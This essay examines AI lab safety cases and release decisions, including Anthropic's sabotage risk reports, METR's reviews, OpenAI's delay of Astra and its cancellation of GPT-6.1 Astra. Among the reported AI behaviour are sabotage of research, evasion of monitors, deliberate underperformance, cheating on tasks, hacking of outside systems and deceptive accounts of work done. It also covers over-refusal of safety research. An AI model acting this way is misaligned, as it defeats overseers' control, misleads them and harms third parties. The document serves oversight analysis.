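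Anthropic originally hoped to base its safety case on three separate arguments, that a model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, did not intend to, and would be caught by staff if it tried. Samuel Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, explains why this failed. Without monitoring, current models could already do serious harm. He was fairly convinced that they had no lasting bad intentions, but could not rule out rare lapses in which something disrupts a model's normal behaviour. And no frontier lab had all the infrastructure needed to catch sabotage reliably. His team instead defended a few dozen smaller claims.

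### Would the model sabotage its developer's research?

A model that helps with safety research could alter experimental results so that an unsafe method appears to work. The table gives a short case that Claude Opus 4.6 would not do this. The evidence comes from Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, and the gaps in the case come from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

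| Smaller claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no lasting aim that would lead it to sabotage research | Simulated scenarios, interpretability work and monitoring of early use found no sign of one | The model may have recognised the scenarios as artificial |
| It could not hide such an aim | It is unreliable at complex tasks, and staff tested its ability to sabotage work covertly | In one test it was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task unnoticed |
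| Staff would catch it | Automatic checks on employees' use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and reviews of code changes | The checks covered about 10% of that use |

If the checks fall at random, a single act of sabotage has a 90% chance of escaping them. The model would have to commit 22 acts for the checks to have a 90% chance of covering at least one. The monitoring is therefore good evidence against frequent sabotage but weak evidence against a single well-chosen act.

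A reviewer might ask for a more direct test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether frontier models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. UK AISI called the evidence encouraging but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success. UK AISI also found that earlier Claude models often refused to help with safety research. Refusals are easy to see but could slow the research, as sabotage would, so the safety case has to specify which of these behaviours it rules out.

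The lab could also test its own auditors. Anthropic tested its pre-release audits by training three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company openly, for example by deleting data. Catching these models is the least an audit should do, because a model that was trying to hide its sabotage would be harder to catch.

The claims in the table also depend on one another. METR pointed out that Anthropic's arguments against three of its eight routes to catastrophe relied on the same alignment tests, so a flaw in those tests would weaken all three.

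### Looking for evidence that agrees

The main criticism of safety cases is that people assigned to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. They can do this in good faith. They list the dangers they have thought of, which are often the ones they already know how to address, and stop looking when the argument seems complete.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic listed eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe and explained how it had dealt with each. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) argued in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this would be reassuring about other dangers only if Anthropic had not prepared specifically for those eight, just as an exam measures knowledge only if the students have not seen the questions. He also found that Anthropic several times conceded a version of his objection in the report but left its conclusion unchanged.

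A lab can help settle disputes by stating beforehand what evidence would change its mind. METR complained that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would contradict its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous aims. Without such a limit, a lab can describe any new incident as minor. METR also wanted predictions that a test could prove wrong, and a set of alignment tests that developers would never use to improve a model.

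Labs can also change what the safety document has to show. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) chose the term "risk report" because they wanted to describe the existing level of risk rather than argue that it was below a predetermined limit. Bowman adds that in other industries a safety case implies rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI developers don't have. This change removes some of the pressure to reach a particular answer, but a company that has already released a model still prefers a low rating.

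The remaining remedy is to give other people the job of attacking the argument, which Anthropic has tried since 2025.

### The 2025 pilot

Bowman, Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky wrote the first report, on Claude Opus 4. It ran to about 60 pages and took six months, most of it spent gathering information. The team talked to hundreds of people to find out who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. They also found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe then on the list.

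The team concluded that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic (2025) gave no probability because the writers did not think they understood the routes to sabotage well enough to agree on one. This makes the rating hard to use, because one reader might take "very low" to mean one in a thousand and another one in a million, and a release decision could depend on the difference.

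Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote a critical review for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, an internal group that had access to all the same information. They checked the facts, did their own analysis, and disagreed with some of the framing but not with the conclusion. METR, an outside organization, reviewed an unredacted copy of the report and had permission to question staff.

METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, and the most useful item was that training had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception or cheating. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company looked again when METR asked for details, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its risk report. METR also wanted to check Anthropic's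 answers by interviewing employees separately, but had managed only one interview when it published its review.

METR agreed that the risk was low but questioned Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would have to reason in writing to deceive its testers, which would expose the deception. METR thought that simple deception, such as recognising a test and behaving well, might not need written reasoning. METR's first draft of its review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three significant and nine minor ones. Bowman's team did not accept every criticism, but released the report with both reviews attached because they did not want to wait for agreement.

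Opus 4 had been on sale since May when the report came out on October 28, so the reviewers could improve Anthropic's argument but could not affect the release.

### The 2026 reports

Anthropic then committed to writing a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. The next report went much faster. METR received a draft on February 11, 2026, asked the company more than two dozen questions, and sent back its review two weeks later. Anthropic had revised the report by March 3, which led METR to withdraw two significant objections and six minor ones.

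METR's two main disagreements were that evaluation awareness might have made the alignment tests misleading and that there was little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. It also pointed to bad behaviour that the tests had missed. While measuring the models' abilities, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

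METR also questioned Anthropic's use of one Claude model to assess the safety of another. Opus 4.5 read the tasks used in training and scored each from 0 to 100 for whether it might reward power-seeking. No task scored above 18, but the scan failed on 4% of them, which staff then checked briefly. METR recommended using several different AI systems for important reviews and having people check their judgements, because a single system could miss something or collude.

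METR still accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A lab can't have this evidence before it releases a model, so METR would have had to give a less reassuring opinion before the launch, when executives could have acted on it.

METR found a more serious case of the same problem in another document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covered the whole company and included sabotage as one of several sections. Another section argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate research well enough to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence for this inadequate. METR agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests and months of public use, but would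 probably have disagreed if it had seen only what Anthropic first presented.

The method changed again in April, when Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview examined separately whether the model could reason without revealing its reasoning, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. It also covered attempts to defeat the monitoring of training. A reviewer can test these specific points more easily than the general claim that a model could not hide its aims.

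The August report raised the overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also retroactively changed February's rating to "low". Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but it means that the earlier report's reviewers had endorsed a rating the company no longer accepts. Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium". He doubted Anthropic's assurance that it would notice serious misbehaviour, because it had missed three incidents in which models hacked real websites during an evaluation. It found them only after events at OpenAI prompted it to check its records.

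The August report also included a review by Claude, which raised a concern about developers training models on what they measure. A model can read 186 pages faster than any employee, but it may share the faults of the models it reviews. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to ask for an outside review.

METR's independence has been limited. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either of METR's 2026 reviews but did not. METR reworded one minor point to protect confidential details about training. None of the companies covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had the right to approve its text. METR called this a meaningful improvement but said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

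### Sixteen employees

Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer show whether it had crossed the next danger threshold. In February, the company had to rely on expert opinion instead, so it surveyed 16 of its employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

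Eleven of the 16 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It then stated that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. However, it disclosed in correspondence with METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR suggested a more accurate summary, in which 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one had not answered.

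Following up only with the people who gave worrying answers could reduce the number of such answers but not increase it. If some of the other 11 had also misread the question, nobody would have found out. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. An employee may also find it harder to defend a worrying answer to a colleague than to tick a box.

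The survey's wording could also have influenced the answers. Employees read in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR's most damaging criticism was that the most reassuring answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

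It also doubted that employees could answer accurately, because its controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's judgements about AI's effect on their work. The question was also too narrow, since AI could speed up research enormously by doing all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction.

Staff opinion is still useful because employees who use a model every day may notice a weakness that no test covers. Anthropic also disclosed the five unexpected answers in its system card, the document it publishes about a new model. But the survey was better suited to finding reasons to worry than to ruling them out, and Anthropic expected such judgements to become much more ambiguous.

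Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the August report as saying that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. By then Anthropic also had a new test, based on real problems its researchers had solved. According to Mowshowitz, the unreleased model could diagnose 62.8% of them, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic thought a model that scored 85% could replace its research staff. That threshold may be wrong, but an executive can see how close a model is to it, and nobody can change the model's score by arguing about it afterwards.

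### Four ways to decide

When experts still disagree after all the reviews, the lab needs a rule for deciding. Suppose it asks five experts, who judge independently, whether a model is safe to release. Each objects to 70% of dangerous models and 15% of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Majority: at least three of the five must object | 84% | 3% |
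| Most cautious expert: one objection is enough | 99.8% | 56% |
| Veto: one named expert decides | 70% | 15% |
| Written dissent: any objection leads to a further study | 80% | 6% |

The last row assumes that the study confirms 80% of real dangers and wrongly condemns 10% of safe models.

Often only a specialist can see the danger. The example above makes a majority vote look good because it assumes all five experts are equally likely to see it. If the specialist objects to a dangerous model 90% of the time and each of the other four only 10% of the time, a majority vote will stop the model in just 5% of cases, while letting any one expert block release will stop it in 93%. A majority vote also gives power to whoever chooses the voters, as when Thiokol's managers voted without their engineers.

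Following the most cautious expert prevents nearly every disaster in the example but causes many needless delays. If one model in 20 is dangerous, this rule beats a majority vote when a disaster is more than about 63 times as bad as a needless delay. A catastrophe on the scale that labs discuss would easily be that bad. But the rule becomes stricter with every expert the lab consults. With ten, it would stop 80% of safe models, so managers would have a reason to consult fewer people and avoid those who worry most. An expert who knows that her objection alone will stop a launch may also keep quiet unless she is certain.

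Giving one person a veto makes it clear who is responsible, but the lab then depends on that person's knowledge and courage, and everyone who wants to launch knows whom to pressure. If two people each had a veto, as Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer in effect do, they would stop 91% of dangerous models and 28% of safe ones, assuming they judge independently and equally well. But a chief executive has more reasons than most people to want the launch.

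With written dissent, executives still make the decision but must look at the objection first. This is a reasonable compromise if they have time for the study, which this example would require for 56% of safe models and nearly all dangerous ones. Under a deadline, they may file the objection and carry on. They may also get used to dissent. METR grades the problems it finds in Anthropic's reports as minor, significant or critical, where critical means serious enough for METR to reject the main conclusion. In its reviews of the 2025 pilot, the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and the section on automated research, METR found many significant problems and no critical ones, so executives could come to treat significant problems as routine.

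## When have safety findings stopped or changed a release?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's models came too late to stop a launch. In a handful of other cases, most of them from 2026, a lab has delayed, restricted or cancelled a product and given safety as a reason.

### Early delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic later said it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available AI had narrowed. By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that Anthropic limited the first Claude to users it had approved and opened Claude 2 to everyone in July 2023.

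Neither delay is known to have begun with an alarming test result. The leaders of both companies were careful with a new kind of product and had few serious competitors at the time. Anthropic may have missed the chance to launch the first popular chatbot because of its caution, which ended soon after another company launched one.

### The adult chatbot and Mythos Preview

In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely halted work on an "adult mode", a sexually explicit chatbot that its own advisers had objected to. The company said it wanted to do long-term research on how intimate conversations with AI affect users and society, because hard data were lacking. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), which relays the Financial Times, also calls the project another "side quest" that OpenAI had shelved. The decision matched the advisers' wishes, but managers may also have wanted to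 concentrate on the main products. OpenAI gave up any revenue from the feature without giving up its main business.

Anthropic gave up more a month later, when it judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too capable at cyberattacks for general release and restricted who could use it. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic then released a safer version, which its head of product management, Dianne Penn, called "deliberately more conservative". Some customers found it too conservative. By September Anthropic was updating its models to address complaints about cost, data sharing and too many refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

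Safety was not the only obstacle to selling Mythos. *AI 162: Visions of Mythos* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was very expensive to serve and that it was working on efficiency before any general release. Few customers could afford such a model, so Anthropic lost less by delaying it as a precaution. Amodei's estimate of the lost lead is his own, and he made it while defending his company's record.

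### OpenAI slows down Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in showed that a model could harm outsiders before its release, and led to much closer scrutiny of everything the labs did next.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes the response. Staff first stopped frontier models in the company's research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could safely resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It had previously monitored closely only the work it considered riskiest, but it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

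Astra, OpenAI's next model, had no part in the break-in. But on August 7 OpenAI announced that its own evaluations could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability. Under its framework, a model is Critical in this area if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a general goal.

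The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, and the company told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Meanwhile, in further tests, Astra built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. In another test, it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

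On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced that its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited group of organisations got it first and paying customers soon afterwards, while only trusted testers could use its strongest cyber abilities. Under the framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive, but OpenAI's announcements do not name the person who made it.

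The delay was expensive, though OpenAI did not give a total. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and OpenAI told customers it would not pass that cost on to them. Many research projects also stood idle while engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so its safety researchers lost less time than their colleagues.

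### Was Astra safe enough to release?

OpenAI tested whether people could trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. They would still have to get past separate automatic filters and account monitoring. OpenAI therefore had to rely on several safeguards, and the refusal rate alone doesn't show how well the combination would work.

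Astra also seemed less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misbehave on its own. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. A clean record doesn't rule out rare failures, as with the shuttle's safe flights before Challenger. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and explained how this test related to the model's training.

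The most worrying result in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) was that Astra could evade monitors when OpenAI instructed it to in adversarial tests. It could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating thoughts in its reasoning. More reassuringly, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of 54,000 internal coding tasks.

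Those two findings are hard to separate. If monitors catch less of what a model does, the number of flags will fall even if its behaviour stays the same. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and monitors caught 80. If Astra misbehaved in 80 tasks and monitors caught half, the number of flags would also halve, though misbehaviour fell by only a fifth. Astra's clean record in the hacking simulation suggests some of the improvement is real, since that test measured what the model did.

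Because of the threshold, OpenAI had to add safeguards, delay the model and restrict its most dangerous abilities. Even Astra's testers couldn't tell whether the resulting release was safe.

### Anthropic sees no need to slow down

That August, Anthropic argued that it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report. It told Axios that those safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

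The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to invent online identities and slip malicious code into an open-source project. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that 17 of these involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's review of 141,000 test runs also found the three hacks it had missed. Staff had mistakenly given the models in those hacks internet access, so the models had not broken out of a secure environment. That suggests careless testing, which a lab can correct without stopping its research, but the models still attacked real organisations once they were online.

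The two companies may have behaved differently partly because their rules differed. OpenAI's framework still required it to act on a particular finding. In February, Anthropic had removed its unconditional commitment to pause, so its managers could decide that better safeguards were enough. Two companies are too few to prove this, and OpenAI's break-in was more serious and more public.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

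On Friday, September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was investigating several incidents from the summer in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites. In one, agents found keys that gave access to data at the Department of Education, though they retrieved only public information. Within hours the company paused training of its latest models, its second pause in three months. OpenAI promised not to resume until it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to need more pauses as the technology developed, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.

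The following Monday, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had gone beyond the tasks users authorised without checking with them, and it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers.

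This is the clearest case so far of a lab rejecting a finished model because of its behaviour. The High and Critical thresholds measure what a model can do, so they set no limit on deception or on ignoring a user's instructions. After its sycophantic update of 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and here it did so. It made the decision publicly the day before its annual developer conference, where it would have liked to present a new flagship model.

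The sacrifice was limited, though, because OpenAI skipped one update to its best model and kept selling the previous version. It had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. A spokesperson said more models were on the way, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The smaller GPT-6.1 Sol also went on sale. It would be harder to cancel a model that a competitor had already surpassed.

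OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. It priced the model 20% below GPT-6 Astra and advertised better results at professional and scientific work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI rated the model Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology and chemistry. It was also the company's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development, as InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports.

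OpenAI strengthened its monitoring for unauthorised actions, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*. That addresses one of the two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, but a monitor can stop a model from exceeding its instructions without making it less likely to try. Comparing GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra on the tests that the earlier model failed would help show whether the model itself had improved. Comparing them on tests that OpenAI had not used while fixing the problem would be even more informative.

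### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic also slowed down. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

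Anthropic also paused the general release of some newer models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as writing that such setbacks had led to "costly delays". The company had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Moving staff is better evidence of a real change than a new release date, because those engineers can't easily keep working on capabilities at the same time.

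The blogger at techtrenches.dev is more sceptical. In its October listing documents, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, which it later presented to the public as an example of responsible development. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so customers had new products throughout. Smaller research projects also continued. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds were due to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

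These facts show that the delay hurt Anthropic less than the headlines suggested. It could still have slowed work on the next model, because an engineer who spends six weeks fixing security flaws isn't improving that model. Anthropic is also unlikely to have invented the delay, because a false statement to investors in its listing documents would expose it to legal action.

### The debate over unreleased models

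On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be made safe for the public. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said these models were far more powerful than anything on sale and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

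Some of her sources feared that executives would put profits before safety, and employees at more than one company thought executives underestimated the risks. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back a model even to its own disadvantage, and added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

We can't tell from two dozen anonymous sources what share of employees hold these views, and worried employees have more reason to speak to a reporter. Still, the companies did not dispute in their replies that the models posed a serious problem. If Mills is right, this case only partly matches the outcome Soares feared. People have noticed the warning signs, and at least some of these models remain unreleased, but those who want training to stop have not persuaded their managers.

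### Why a model can be dangerous without a release

Keeping a model inside the company prevents some harm. Criminals can't ask it for help with cyberattacks, and far fewer people can trick it into ignoring its safeguards. But a misaligned model with access to a lab's computers could still copy its own weights, sabotage research or attack other companies without an outside user. The models behind the Hugging Face break-in, for example, had never been on sale.

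OpenAI's assessment of Astra distinguished misuse by other people from harmful actions by the model itself, and applied the second concern to internal development as well as release. OpenAI aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes after its newer monitoring system spots something suspicious. If the alarm is of the most serious kind and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A fast model could do a great deal in that hour unless another safeguard stopped it first.

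Internal models can also help build their successors. Anthropic described an unreleased system called Model 2 in its August Risk Report. The company had no plans to release the model, but its staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios. If such a model introduced subtle faults into code or training data, those faults could reach a later model that the company released.

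The company would also learn less about a model it never released, because millions of customers may find a rare fault that a few thousand employees miss. METR's confidence in Opus 4.6 was based partly on the model's record in public use. Releasing a model that could do irreversible harm is a dangerous way to gather this evidence, but without a release the lab has to rely more on its own tests.

Anthropic has postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and introduced a 14-day wait before staff can use a newly trained frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* points out that the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for the whole industry.

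UNN also reports a METR finding that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that speed, two weeks of research achieves what would take about four without AI, so if Anthropic gave up AI help completely for 14 days, it would lose about two weeks' worth of unaided progress. The actual loss is smaller because staff can keep using older models. The rule also exempts work on safety and security, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

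A lab that keeps its best models to itself may still profit from them. Axios describes one proposal in which companies would sell products based on the models' work without giving customers the models. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Results like this in medicine or engineering could earn companies a lot of money, which would give them a reason to keep using a model they considered too dangerous to release.

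### What made the labs act?

The table compares the most likely reason for each decision with another reason that would have pushed the lab in the same direction.

| Decision | Most likely reason | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps the first Claude for research | Its leaders' caution | No competitor yet sold a popular chatbot |
| OpenAI halts its adult chatbot | Advisers' objections and a lack of evidence | It was a distraction from the main products |
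| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | The model's cyber abilities | It was very expensive to run |
| OpenAI delays Astra | The written Critical threshold | The Hugging Face break-in and pressure from officials |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Staff found deception and overstepping in tests | It had just launched other models and was under intense scrutiny |
| Anthropic delays its next model | Its leaders' concern about theft and alignment | Worried employees and public calls for a slowdown |

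A written threshold had the most obvious effect on Astra. OpenAI set the threshold years before its staff knew which model would meet it, and acted when they could not rule out that Astra had. Nobody had to persuade the chief executive that cyber ability mattered. But OpenAI can rewrite its own rules. It began to do so in August, when its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

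The Hugging Face break-in probably influenced OpenAI's decisions more than any rule did. The company's first pause directly followed the break-in, and its two later decisions came while officials and the public were watching it closely. OpenAI insists that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the incident. Without the break-in, OpenAI might still have delayed Astra, since the threshold would have applied anyway. It is less clear that the company would have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for faults that the framework's thresholds did not cover.

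The influence of safety staff is the hardest to measure. They produced the evidence that managers needed to act in the Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra cases, but we don't know whether they had to argue for the cancellation or whether the chief executive already agreed. In 2025, when there was no comparable scandal, OpenAI's managers overruled the experts who disliked the sycophantic update. The same kind of warning may have had more influence in September 2026 because ignoring it had become riskier for the company.

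### The decisions outsiders never see

A list of announced delays gives a poor idea of how often safety findings change a release. Suppose labs find serious problems in 20 models, release 15 anyway and hold back five. If they announce four of those five decisions and say nothing about the other 16 models, it will look to outsiders as though labs always act on serious findings, when they do so a quarter of the time.

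The public record could also understate the influence of safety staff. A lab may drop a model over safety problems before it has a name or a launch date, and see no reason to tell anyone. Anthropic says it routinely trains exploratory models that it never intends to release, and safety problems may end some of these projects. But an unreleased model is not proof of caution, because a lab may have held it back for being slow, expensive or no better than the last one.

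Even an announced delay is hard to check. Only Anthropic knows when it meant to begin pretraining its next model, and only Anthropic will decide whether its security and alignment work is good enough for pretraining to start in January. Evaluators inside the company might help, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs have not given such evaluators the full employee-like access they were promised, partly to protect the labs' intellectual property.

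Labs also choose when to disclose incidents that would let outsiders judge their decisions. According to KTVU, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May 2026, but Google did not disclose this until September 18, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Until then, the public could not ask whether the attacks should delay Google's next release.

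## Should safety staff stay, speak out or leave?

Outsiders often learn how a lab makes its decisions from someone who has just resigned. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes the choice such a person faces. When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or try to change it (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes them try voice first.

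Managers have more reason to listen to people who might leave. Suppose a lab's safety researchers want a two-week delay that would cost $50 million, and replacing any one of them would cost $10 million. A threat from one researcher won't change the decision. If ten would leave together, the lab would lose $100 million, so it should agree to the delay if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that they mean it. Once they have left, the lab can no longer avoid that loss by delaying. OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave.

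Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality often leave first, although they would have complained most effectively. Unlike a shopper who changes brands, an AI researcher who quits for fear of a catastrophe could still be killed by one the lab causes. Hirschman noticed that people who would still be affected by an organisation after leaving may stay because they think it would do more harm without them. The worse it behaves, the stronger that reason seems, so they may never leave. One of his examples was American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts.

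### The departures of 2024

Eight people known for their concern about AI safety left OpenAI in the months up to May 2024, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. They included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike of the Superalignment team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, wrote that he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. OpenAI fired two of the eight, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, though Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had leaked.

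The number of departures overstates the number of protests, because people also leave for more ordinary reasons. Buck Shlegeris has talked to many people who left leading labs because they thought their employers were not cautious enough. He says most of them found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, and most did not directly criticise the company afterwards.

### Coxon and Robinson

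Two more researchers resigned publicly in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that it was hard to make an organisation's principles govern its actions (Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*).

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 drew far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, which makes models more capable. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said many at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but thought nobody else would act responsibly.

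Coxon had raised his concerns with his managers and considered a safety role, but decided that even safety work at Anthropic would make him complicit in the race, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor (Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*). He was objecting to the race and the shortcuts he expected it to cause, not reporting misconduct.

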